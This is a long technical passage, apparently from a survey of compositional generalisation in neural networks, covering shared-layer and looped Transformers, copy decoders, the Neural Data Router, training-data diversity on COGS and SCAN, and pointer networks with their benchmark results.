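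The same option cut accuracy from 44% to 2% in another task, where the network had to write out a list twice. The distance between a digit in the second copy and its source grows with the length of the list, so a bias towards distance-based rules, which suited the previous task, causes errors on longer lists.

### Applying one layer many times

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced shared layers. The network applies one layer repeatedly, refining every token's vector at each step. It also receives markers for each token's position and the current step number. In one version, each token can stop early, after which its vector stays fixed while the others continue to change.

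The bAbI dataset has 20 kinds of question about short stories. When trained on all 20 together, a standard Transformer had an error rate of 22.1% and the Universal Transformer 0.5%. The version of the Universal Transformer that can stop processing a token early used an average of 2.3 steps per token when the answer needed one fact from the story and 3.8 when it needed three. The test questions were new examples of kinds seen in training, so these results provide little evidence about recombination.

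Sharing weights across layers should help a transformer recombine operations, because an unshared layer can use only what it has learned itself. Suppose a network carries out the first editing instruction in layer 1 and the second in layer 2. If "reverse" always comes first in training, only layer 1 learns to reverse, and the network will fail on a test item that puts "reverse" second. With shared layers, an operation learned at one step is available at every step. This fits the gains on PCFG SET, which tests whether the network can apply familiar functions in new pairs.

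In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a network has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then his spouse as Yoko Ono. The researchers created 40,000 artificial facts and trained networks on all of them, along with many two-step questions like this one. They left 5% of the facts out of those questions, then tested the networks on two-step questions that paired the omitted facts with each other.

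A four-layer Transformer failed this test completely, but it learned to pass when the same four layers were applied twice. An eight-layer Transformer that does not share weights between layers does the same amount of calculation, but its accuracy stayed at zero however long it trained. Decoding its intermediate vectors showed that it often completed the first step, reaching the equivalent of John Lennon. It could not take the second step because nothing in training had led it to store those facts in its later layers, where that step happens.

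The looped network first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions of the same kind almost perfectly, and only much later passed the test by combining the reserved facts. Early stopping on ordinary validation data would have ended training before this last stage.

Sharing weights across loops lets a transformer reuse a computation but does not force it to. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block, applied eight times, to follow a path of eight steps through a graph. The intermediate answers showed that a single network can run different algorithms in different loops, rather than taking one step in each. The same parameters act on different vectors in each loop, so their effect can change.

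In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), looped Transformers were trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep. Their accuracy fell sharply towards chance on deeper expressions, even when they had learned to handle the training depths. A much more constrained looped design stayed exact at every depth.

### Copying words and changing the output format

A standard Transformer produces each output word by scoring the whole vocabulary. Ontañón and colleagues added a copy decoder, which also produces a second set of probabilities by attending to the input and giving each input word the weight of the positions where it stands. This is a soft pointer, a mechanism that pointer networks use as their whole output. The network mixes the two:

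p = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂

where p₁ comes from the vocabulary scores, p₂ from the input and w is the share given to the first.

With a copy decoder, a network can learn one rule for copying a noun from the input instead of a separate rule for each noun. In COGS, it can then write "hedgehog" as an object without having learned to produce that word in that role. With one kind of relative position encoding, adding the copy decoder raised accuracy from 15.9% to 51.1% on COGS and from 37.4% to 52.7% on the held-out function pairs of PCFG SET. Copying can't help in the same way on SCAN, because the input word "jump" and the output action JUMP are different tokens.

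Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Network | Addition | Writing a list twice | PCFG SET, held-out pairs | COGS | SCAN, "jump" | Average of 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.5% | 0% | 43.4% | 17.7% | 0.3% | 13.7% |
| Relative positions | 97.8% | 1.7% | 37.4% | 15.9% | 1.0% | 34.6% |
| Copy decoder | 97.7% | 28.3% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 40.3% |
| More and wider layers | 95.7% | 52.3% | 77.0% | 46.2% | 0.4% | 46.4% |
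| Shared layers | 99.1% | 88.2% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 0.2% | 52.7% |

The average rises at every step, but much of the rise comes from tasks that test longer inputs. No version got more than 2% on SCAN's held-out "jump" commands. Ontañón and colleagues attribute this to how little information the training data contains about "jump". Sharing layers lowered the COGS score in four of the six network sizes they tried.

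Averages can also hide losses within one benchmark. A six-layer version with all the changes beat the original design on COGS overall. But on passive sentences whose verb had appeared only in the active voice during training, it scored 0%, compared with 60.4% for the original design.

The largest gain on COGS came from changing the network's output. Instead of generating a formula, the network gave each input word five tags, including the other word it depends on and its role, and a fixed program turned the tags into the formula. Accuracy reached 78.4%. The best tagging network scored 29.9% on phrases like "the cake on the plate" in subject position, where every network that generated the formula directly scored zero or close to it. On deeper nesting of such phrases, the best tagging network scored 68.1%.

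Part of the failure on structural generalisation probably came from writing the answer rather than reading the sentence. Giving each word one set of tags also guarantees an output of the right length. But a person has to design the tags for each task, which supplies some of the structure the network was supposed to learn. A similar change to CFQ let the network write lists instead of spelling out every pairing, and raised accuracy from about 30% to as much as 55.5%.

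The choice of programming library also affected results. Ontañón and colleagues could not reproduce some of theirs in a different library until they matched the initial parameter values and moved a normalisation step.

### The Neural Data Router

Shared layers make every operation available at every step, but the network must also apply the operations in the right order. The expression "b a d 101", where b, a and d are functions and 101 is a symbol, means b(a(d(101))), so the network must apply d first, then a, then b. A standard Transformer changes every token's vector at every layer, whether or not the token's input is ready.

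Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, gave a Transformer with shared layers two new parts. The first is a copy gate (unrelated to the copy decoder), which lets a token wait. At each step the network computes a proposed new vector u for a token whose current vector is h, along with a gate g whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The next vector is

h′ = g ⊙ u + (1 − g) ⊙ h

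where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When g is close to 0, the token passes through the layer unchanged. The gate depends on what the token has just read from the others, so it can open when the input arrives. At the start of training the gates let through only about 5% of each proposed change, so waiting is the default.

The second part, geometric attention, prefers the nearest match. For each pair of positions, the network turns the dot product of query and key into a match probability Pᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The attention weight is the probability that j matches and that nothing closer to i does:

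aᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ × Πₖ (1 − Pᵢₖ)

where the product runs over every position k that is closer to i than j is. If three tokens each match with probability 0.9, the nearest gets a weight of 0.9, the next 0.09 and the third 0.009. A softmax would give them equal weights. Tokens further away than the match can't dilute its weight either, however many there are, which avoids one cause of the blurring described earlier. An extra term tells the network whether a token lies to the left or the right, and the researchers found this essential.

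In "b a d 101", the token for d attends to the symbol beside it, d's gate opens, and its vector becomes the result. The same happens for a, and then for b. Csordás and colleagues saw the gates open in this order when they inspected a trained network.

Training used chains of up to five functions, and testing used chains of nine or ten, written in either order. The other two tasks were arithmetic with brackets and ListOps (nested operations on lists, such as taking the maximum). Both had up to five levels of nesting in training and seven or eight in the test.

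| Network | Functions in reading order | Functions in reverse order | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 13% | 12% | 47% | 74% |
| Relative positions | 23% | 13% | 77% | 79% |
| Relative positions and gate | 99% | 19% | – | – |
| Geometric attention, no gate | 16% | 15% | – | – |
| Geometric attention and gate | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Neither part is enough alone. The function-chain baselines already shared their layers, but this wasn't enough without a way to delay computation. A bidirectional LSTM also scored 100% on the chains, where computation follows the order of the sequence, but only 82% on arithmetic and 57% on ListOps, where computation can start in the middle.

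In all three tasks, only the number of steps is new at test time, so the results concern length generalisation. The network can output only a single symbol, so without modification it can't produce the sequences that SCAN and COGS require.

### Combining a question with a picture

*On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) compared six networks on questions about coloured letters in a 10 × 10 grid. A simple question might be whether there is a red "a" or where it is. Longer questions join simple ones with "if", "then" and "else".

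Two of the six models were recurrent networks. A third was a Transformer that processed the question and the grid as one sequence, and a fourth processed them separately and combined the results in an MLP. The last two used cross-attention. In one, the question supplied the queries and the grid supplied the keys and values. The other followed the Perceiver, a design in which a separate set of vectors attends first to the question and then to the grid.

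The first test varied the number of distractors, or irrelevant objects. After training on grids with one to five distractors, the two networks with cross-attention still did very well with up to 40, while the others got markedly worse as the number grew. The second test used new combinations of familiar objects and question types. All six networks scored above 78%, compared with a chance level of 33%, and the two with cross-attention scored above 97%.

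New combinations inside an "if" question were harder. The Perceiver did best with 65.7%, ahead of a recurrent network with 54.1%. But the Perceiver's score had already fallen by more than 20 points, from at least 98% on the training data to 75.4% on new examples of question structures it had trained on. It fell by about another 10 points on the new combinations.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of cross-attention, because the Transformer that read everything as one sequence had a single attention layer with one head, and so fewer attention steps than the Perceiver. When Ito and colleagues gave a similar Transformer up to four layers and eight heads, it also did very well with distractors and new combinations, and extra layers helped more than extra heads.

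Every network trained on questions with zero or one "if" scored at or below chance on larger questions, which had two or three. Relative positions and extra layers did not help. Ito and colleagues suggest that a new combination only requires the network to put different content into a structure from training, whereas a larger question has a structure that was not in training. The Neural Data Router did handle deeper structures, but it trained on every depth from one to five, while these networks trained on only two sizes of question.

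### Binding values to roles

All the networks so far have to discover for themselves that "red" is a colour and "square" a shape. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, built the distinction into the attention step. They use tensor product representations, which go back to Paul Smolensky's work in 1990. Each object is a sum

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

where rⱼ is a role such as colour, fⱼ is the value that fills it, such as red, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In their experiments each role is a vector with a single 1 in it, so the object is simply a table with one row for each role. A red square has "red" in its colour row and "square" in its shape row.

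TPR-Attention searches for objects with a given value in one role, reads another role from the matches, transforms the result and writes it into a role of the output. For example, it can search for objects whose colour is yellow and retrieve the shape of a yellow triangle. Red is the same vector in a red square as in a red circle, which is the kind of reuse that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing in the networks of their day.

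The test task gives the network two objects and the name of one property. The network must output the first object with that property taken from the second. For example, given a blue square, a red circle and the instruction "colour", it should output a red square. One split holds out red squares. The others hold out either squares or large objects in part of the image. The held-out combination sometimes appears in an input and sometimes only in the correct output.

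A harder version of the task added another row that mixed two properties, such as shape and colour, so that changing one property also changed the mixture. In both versions, over five runs, one layer of TPR-Attention had a lower error on held-out combinations than one layer of ordinary attention or of a ResNet, a network that adds corrections to its input.

The advantage is real but comes from a favourable setting. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz supplied the properties by hand instead of having the network find them in images. The task is to replace the value of one role, which is exactly what the new layer makes easy, although the other networks also had a built-in way to copy the first object. They report errors rather than percentages of correct answers, and nobody yet knows whether the advantage holds in networks with several layers. The two researchers acknowledge most of these limits.

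### Whether one design can suit every task

Several of these changes helped one task and harmed another. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how much the effects of design choices depend on the task by letting the training data shape part of the architecture. They replaced the fixed non-linear function in a Transformer's MLPs and the exponential in its softmax with adjustable piecewise-linear functions.

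The researchers tuned the curves on one part of the data while training the networks' other parameters as usual on the rest. Several networks with different random initialisations shared the same curves, so the curves couldn't adapt to the quirks of one network. The researchers then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

On small algorithmic tasks, the tuned designs were often much better. They learned addition two to three times as fast as a standard Transformer, and their results varied less between runs. For list copying, the researchers tuned the curves on lists of up to 15 items but trained the other parameters on lists of at most ten. The tuned design copied longer lists better than the untuned one, though it did not solve the problem.

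Gains from tuning a design for one algorithmic task seldom carried over to others. A design tuned for addition also helped with addition written backwards, but many tuned designs did worse than a standard Transformer on other tasks. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over from one dataset to another. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard Transformer suits language much better than it suits algorithms.

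This does not yet show that the biases are incompatible. Each design was tuned for a single task, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether tuning for several tasks at once would find a design that works for all of them. Their tests measure learning speed, accuracy on familiar kinds of example and length generalisation. Unlike SCAN and COGS, they do not hold out particular combinations, so a design tuned for recombination might transfer better or worse than these did.

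## Training data as a rival explanation to architecture

A Transformer may fail on a held-out combination because its training set does too little to favour the intended rule, although researchers tend to blame the network. Kim and Linzen concluded from COGS that both Transformers and LSTMs are worse at combining structures than at putting known words into familiar structures. Yao and Koller made a similar claim in the title of *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022), which refers to models that read one sequence and write another. If the training data is at fault, changing it without changing the network should remove the failure.

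### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues tested this with a property they call type diversity, the number of different constructors (roughly, grammar rules) that build phrases of a given type. One constructor builds "a cat" and "the mice" by joining a determiner to a noun. Another builds "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" by adding a prepositional phrase. Adding "a giraffe" to the training data leaves the type diversity of noun phrases unchanged, but adding "a dog eating a bone" raises it.

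COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "the cake", and longer phrases like "the cake on the plate". The longer phrases appear in training only as objects. Because hundreds of nouns appear in the same roles, the training data gives a network much stronger evidence that nouns are interchangeable than that "the cake" and "the cake on the plate" belong to the same category.

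Moisio and colleagues tested Transformers on sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject, a kind of sentence that never appeared in training. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set and trained 12 Transformers on each version. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training set | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
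| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row controls for the amount of data. It has about as many words as the last row, but its extra sentences only swap new words into old patterns. Verb tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and their small gain is well within the variation between runs. That variation was large, with a standard deviation of 18 points for relative clauses.

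This experiment also tests the claim in *ReCOGS* that the notation causes much of the difficulty. In COGS's training formulas, the lowest-numbered variables almost never belong to a noun with a prepositional phrase, because such nouns never come first in the sentence. *ReCOGS* added phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects, and accuracy rose from 0% to 24.7%. If numbering and word order were the obstacle, adding these phrases to subjects alone should work just as well. When Moisio and colleagues tried this, accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 32.0% when the phrases appeared in both roles. The network apparently needs training examples with the new phrases in objects, where prepositional phrases also occur, before it treats the two kinds of phrase as the same type.

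They then built 120 versions of SCAN to compare words and structures on equal terms. They held out the verb "jump", the pattern "opposite" and an invented pattern that reorders three phrases, leaving one simple use of each in training. Accuracy was about 0–3% when the training data had few other members of the same type, and reached 60–90% when it had many. Structures were no harder than words. However, each structure in these datasets has its own marker word, so learning a new structure may be more like learning a new verb than it is in COGS.

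More diversity sometimes lowered accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in the training set, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns cut accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%. The datasets were all about the same size, so each added pattern left fewer examples of everything else.

The gains were also uneven on SLOG, an extension of COGS with more structural tests. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of the new noun phrases. Accuracy on one test of nesting rose from near zero to around 80%, but on relative clauses in subjects it rose only from 0% to 1.8%. The notation affected results here too. On questions like "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", networks often wrote the symbol for the unknown person twice. Reordering the terms of the formulas without changing their meaning cut this error from 63.2% of outputs to 18.1%.

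Experiments on images give similar evidence. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount of data separately from its diversity, and found that diversity, rather than amount, drove generalisation to new combinations.

### The conflict with compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on CFQ falls as compound divergence rises, and suggested that this measure captures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation. Moisio and colleagues found the opposite on SCAN, where accuracy rose with compound divergence. The correlations were 0.94 for the new verb, 0.96 for the new verb-phrase pattern and 0.89 for the new reordering pattern.

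Both results can be true because changing either the training set or the test set can increase the compound divergence between them. Keysers and colleagues increased it by making the test combinations less like those in training. Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and filled the training set with constructors that the test didn't contain. So we can't judge how hard a test is from compound divergence alone. The new constructors also raised atom divergence, which Keysers and colleagues had kept close to zero, so the finding on CFQ may still hold for splits built their way.

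### Whether structural tests are fair

Some researchers think it is unreasonable to expect any learner to pass COGS's structural tests. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test of fairness based on a very simple learner, which works through the parts of an expression and looks up each step in a table of the function–argument pairs it saw in training. A training set is fair if it fills in every table entry the test needs.

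The condition allows new words if they have the same logical form as words already seen in that role. A test may therefore use "the hedgehog" as an object for the first time, but not "the cake on the plate" as a subject, because its formula has a different shape from that of any subject in training. All three of COGS's structural tests are unfair by this standard.

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argued that the structural test with prepositional phrases in subjects is ill-posed. They showed that a lexical test gets harder when the held-out word no longer resembles others of its class, and that the structural test gets easier when some test examples are added to the training set. They also found that pretrained language models, whose pretraining data contains such subjects, have no trouble with the structural test.

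Moisio and colleagues reply that these results only show that some structural tests are harder than some lexical ones. They accept that Geiger's condition is enough to make a test fair, but deny that a fair test has to meet it. People understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered, so it seems reasonable to require the same of a network.

People have heard a huge variety of noun phrases as subjects. Comparing models with people therefore justifies expecting structural generalisation after varied training, but not necessarily after training on COGS alone.

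The distinction between fair and unfair tests is also less clear than Geiger's condition suggests. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) measures how much of COGS's test set the training data support, without training a network. For words that appear in training only on their own, the data give full support only if one assumes that words of the same class are interchangeable. The lexical tests therefore depend on the learner's inductive bias too.

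The failure on subjects also occurs outside Transformers. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system based on a grammar whose operations have a direction, left or right. It scored 100% on all 18 lexical tests in COGS but 0% on prepositional phrases in subjects, because the training data never required the operation on that side of the verb.

### Combinations that only look new

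A combination of functions can be missing from the training data even though the data includes another combination that computes the same thing. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call two chains of functions "composition equivalent" if they give the same output for every input. For example, finding the most frequent letter in a string and then sorting the result gives the same answer as sorting the string and then finding its most frequent letter.

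One study trained small Transformers to apply chains of functions to random six-letter strings. "Direct" networks output only the final answer, while "step-by-step" networks also output the result of each function. One set of functions consisted of six random letter substitutions, chosen so that no two chains were equivalent. After training on 80% of the chains, direct networks scored 0% on the remaining chains, even those of only two functions.

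The researchers then added a function that does nothing, and the direct networks became nearly perfect. The chain "A, nothing, B" does the same as "A, B, nothing", so most of the held-out chains now had an equivalent in training. Step-by-step networks were nearly perfect with or without the extra function.

A second set of functions included sorting and extracting vowels, which make many chains partly equivalent. For this set, the researchers counted two chains as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs. On chains of six functions, direct networks scored close to zero when no test chain had an equivalent in the training data, and about 78% when every test chain had one.

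The 1% threshold is very loose, so Pruthi and colleagues also tried stricter ones. With thresholds of 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, direct networks scored 8%, 28%, 68% and 84% on chains with no equivalent in training. They attribute the 84% to weaker equivalences that the strict threshold misses, rather than to successful recombination. The scores fit this explanation because each is below its threshold, so a network that just applied the most similar chain it knew could do as well.

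SCAN also contains different commands with the same answer, such as "walk and run" and "run after walk", so in a random split most test commands with "and" or "after" have an equivalent in the training set. The held-out "jump" commands have no equivalent there, because no training command produces JUMP together with other actions.

Pruthi and colleagues also studied module coverage, which is how well the training chains cover the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. For each position in a chain, they calculate

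Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of test chains with function i in that position and qᵢ is the share of training chains. They average this over positions, and make a similar calculation for pairs of neighbouring functions. The result is zero when training and test match. As the gap between positions grew, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of network, so writing out the steps doesn't remove the need for coverage. Step-by-step networks trained on one chain length also did well only at lengths close to it.

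*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar weakness. Transformers trained on a few chains of functions could handle a vast number of new ones, especially when they wrote out the steps. But when each function always had the same place in the training chains, the networks failed on some chains that changed the order. Networks that answered without writing out the steps had some success on letter substitutions. Pruthi and colleagues attributed this to the experiment padding chains with a function that does nothing and scoring training and test chains together.

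The effect extends to larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy on new programs improved substantially if the fine-tuning data contained other programs for the same function, but very little otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. However, real programs differ in many ways at once, so equivalence may not be the only cause.

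### Recombination in plain MLPs

If data matter this much, even a network with no special mechanism for combining parts might recombine them. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested ordinary MLPs, which have no attention. Their artificial tasks come from a set of M modules, each a matrix Θₘ of random numbers. A task selects up to K modules and turns an input x into

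y = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

where zₖ is the strength of module k, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. The MLP receives x and a description of the task, and has to predict y.

Larger networks and more training tasks both improved predictions on held-out combinations of modules. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With 16 modules combined in threes, the networks explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This was true whether the task was described by a plain list of strengths, a sentence, a scrambled code or a set of worked examples, though some of these formats needed a larger network.

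Redhardt and colleagues also proved that an MLP can approximate any such family of tasks to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many neurons. The proof does not show that training will find this compact solution.

Each module must appear in at least one training task, and the modules must be connected, meaning that they don't split into groups that never appear together. If modules 1 and 2 only ever occur together, and 3 and 4 only with each other, then different sets of modules can produce identical training data but give different results when 1 is combined with 3. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but rare modules noticeably lowered accuracy. The paper's first version was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later title added "can", which is more accurate given these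 conditions.

A linear decoder (a weighted sum of a layer's values) could recover which modules the task used, and how strongly, from the hidden layers of networks that succeeded. The better the decoder worked, the better the network generalised. When the description was a plain list of strengths, the input contained this information, but networks that failed had lost it by their deeper layers. Redhardt and colleagues proved that any network that solves nearly all the tasks must carry this information, so some form of decodability is unavoidable, but it is surprising that a linear decoder is enough.

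These tasks are an easy form of recombination. The modules are added together, so their order doesn't matter, and the input always has the same size. The results show that a network can do some recombination without modules or attention, but they don't show that an MLP could learn SCAN's "twice".

### Training on many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the data in a different way, by training a standard Transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own word meanings. In each task, the network saw a few instructions with their correct outputs and had to answer new instructions. Memorising a word's meaning didn't help, because the word meant something else in the next task.

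The network was about as accurate as people on an invented language and made similar mistakes. For SCAN and COGS, the researchers made new tasks by reassigning the meanings of words. Error rates were at most 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" and "around right" splits and 0.87% on COGS's lexical tests. The error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and COGS's structural tests.

One objection is that the network had only learned the distribution of tasks. A new language from the same generator is a new example of a familiar kind, so this may be ordinary generalisation, with tasks as the examples. Lake and Baroni accept that their method doesn't let the network handle tasks outside that distribution. Within each task, the network still recombines words using meanings it has only just been given. But reassigning meanings teaches only that words are interchangeable, which is built into an equivariant network,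 and one would expect a network taught only this to fail on structure, as this one does.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Architecture still matters. Redhardt and colleagues found that Transformers needed fewer training tasks than MLPs to recombine the same modules. Ontañón and colleagues' tagging network correctly handled some prepositional phrases in subjects without any new kinds of noun phrase in its training data. A network's design affects how much evidence it needs to learn the intended rule, so two designs may both score zero on a narrow dataset but differ widely on a richer one.

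A fair comparison therefore trains both networks on the same examples, not just the same number of them, and repeats this at several levels of type diversity and module coverage. The test combinations should compute functions that no training combination computes, or researchers should at least report separate scores for test combinations whose functions also appear in training.

Both networks also need the same output format, the same opportunity to write intermediate steps, and equal care over tuning and when to stop training. Any program around the network must also be the same. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a language model inside a program that can split a long task into short pieces. The combined system handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer than those in training, while the model alone improved less. Much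 of the system's recombination happens in the program, so each call to the network can stay close to what the network can already do.

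## Pointer networks: answering by selecting from the input

A pointer network gives its answer as positions in the input. A network that chooses its output from a fixed vocabulary has trouble with questions whose answers are parts of the input. To sort a list, for example, it has to identify which item comes first, which comes second and so on, but the number of items to choose from changes with the length of the list.

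*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) introduced the design for geometric problems such as finding a convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around a set of points. The answer lists the points on the outline by number. An ordinary network has a separate output score for every symbol it can write, so one built for ten points cannot output "11", and each input size would need its own network. Adding spare symbols would not help much, because training on ten points would not teach the network when to use the eleventh. The network could output coordinates instead, but they might not match any of the input points.

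### Attention scores as the answer

A pointer network has two LSTMs. The first reads the points and produces a vector eⱼ for each one. The second writes the answer, and has a vector dᵢ at step i. To choose the next point, the network scores every input position and applies a softmax:

uⱼ = v · tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂dᵢ)

P(answer i is position j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v are learned, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Earlier translation networks computed attention weights in the same way, then used them to average the input vectors. A pointer network skips the averaging and uses the weights as the answer. The same parameters score every position, so adding a point to the input only adds one score.

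Take five points: 1 at (0.1, 0.1), 2 at (0.5, 0.5), 3 at (0.9, 0.2), 4 at (0.8, 0.9) and 5 at (0.2, 0.8). Point 2 lies inside the shape formed by the others, so the hull is 1, 3, 4, 5 and back to 1. (The training answers start from the hull point with the lowest number and go anticlockwise, which leaves one correct answer per set.)

Suppose the network has just output point 1. It feeds the point's coordinates into the second LSTM and scores the choices again. If the five points score 0, 1, 4, 2 and 0, and the marker that ends the answer scores 0, the softmax gives point 3 a probability of 0.81, point 4 0.11 and point 2 0.04. The network outputs 3 and feeds in its coordinates, and the remaining steps produce 4, 5, 1 and the end marker. Point 1 is the latest input at both the second step and the last, so the LSTM's running summary has to record whether the outline is complete.

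Vinyals and colleagues got the idea for pointer networks when they examined a network with ordinary attention and found that its attention weights were already concentrated on the correct point in the input.

### Tests on larger inputs

When trained and tested on sets of 50 points, a plain LSTM found the exact convex hull 1.9% of the time, an LSTM with ordinary attention 38.9% and a pointer network 72.6%. The two LSTMs work only at the size they trained on, while a pointer network can take sets of any size. The scores below come from a pointer network trained on sets of 5 to 50 points.

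| Points in the test set | Exactly correct hulls | Area of the true hull covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 99.2% |

Vinyals and colleagues call the results at 500 points satisfactory, but this is true only of the area covered. Area coverage can stay high even when the answer is wrong, because leaving out a corner that lies almost on a straight line between its neighbours changes the area very little. *Learning Geometric Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Self-attention and Domain Knowledge* (2021) shows a pointer network's answer that includes points not on the hull but still covers 99.93% of the area.

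Accuracy falls mainly because the individual choices get much worse as the number of candidates grows. Longer answers explain only a small part of the fall, since the hull of 500 random points in a square has about 16 corners on average, compared with about 10 for 50 points. If errors at each step were independent, the scores would correspond to an error rate of about 4% per step at 50 points and 24% at 500.

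The second task was Delaunay triangulation, which divides a set of points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The network found the whole triangulation for 80.7% of sets of five points and 22.6% of sets of ten. For sets of 50, it never found the whole triangulation but got 52.8% of the triangles right. Vinyals and colleagues do not report a test on sets larger than those in training.

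For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the network was trained on optimal tours of 5 to 20 cities. Finding optimal tours for larger sets takes a great deal of computation, so the best comparison for those sets is a standard approximate algorithm.

| Cities | Pointer network's tour | Approximate algorithm's tour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
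| 20 | 3.88 | 3.85 | 1% |
| 25 | 4.30 | 4.24 | 1% |
| 30 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 3% |
| 40 | 5.91 | 5.23 | 13% |
| 50 | 7.66 | 5.79 | 32% |

The researchers also had to restrict the search to valid tours, because the network always points to a real city but can repeat one or leave one out. Without this restriction, it failed to produce a valid tour in at least 10% of cases with more than 20 cities.

In all three tasks, the points are drawn at random from the same square, whatever the size of the set. The tests on larger sets therefore measure length generalisation. None of the tests uses combinations of points that were deliberately left out of the training data while their parts were kept in.

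### What a pointer cannot write

A pure pointer network can only output symbols from its input, which can be a useful inductive bias for held-out combinations. Suppose the commands in the toy language of "walk", "run" and "jump" used the action symbols themselves, so that the correct answer to "JUMP twice" was JUMP JUMP. A learner that follows the odd rule would answer RUN RUN, but a pointer network can't, because RUN is not in the input. Of the twelve possible answers, only JUMP and JUMP JUMP would remain, and the network would still have to learn how many times to point.

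A pure pointer network can't produce anything absent from the input. In the real SCAN, the input word "jump" and the output action JUMP are different tokens, so the network would get every command wrong. It also couldn't write the sum of two numbers unless the digits of the answer were in the input.

Pure pointers are still useful when the answer has to be a position. *MemTab* (2026) uses two of them to organise text in a memory. One chooses where to split the text into chunks, and the other chooses tokens from each chunk to index it. Both use nearly the same scoring formula as the 2015 network.

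### Mixing copying with a vocabulary

Most writing tasks need both words copied from the input and words that are not in it. Two designs from 2016 and 2017 combined a pointer with an ordinary vocabulary. A later copy decoder did the same and improved results on COGS and PCFG SET.

*Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CopyNet. It puts the scores for writing each vocabulary word and for copying each input word into one softmax, so writing and copying compete directly. After copying a word, it also feeds the vector from that word's position back into the network, which makes it easier to copy the next word in the input.

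The pointer-generator in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) keeps the vocabulary and copying probabilities separate and mixes them with the same formula as the copy decoder. At each step, the network computes a switch g between 0 and 1, then weights the vocabulary probabilities by g and the copying probabilities by 1 − g.

Suppose a news article mentions the tennis player Dominic Thiem, and "Thiem" is not among the 50,000 words in the network's vocabulary, so its probability under the vocabulary distribution is zero. If g is 0.2 and the positions holding "Thiem" have a total attention weight of 0.7, the network still writes the name with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. It can copy a word it has never produced because it has learned where to copy from, which can depend on the surrounding words. Gu and colleagues found that CopyNet could copy fairly long stretches made up entirely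 of unknown words.

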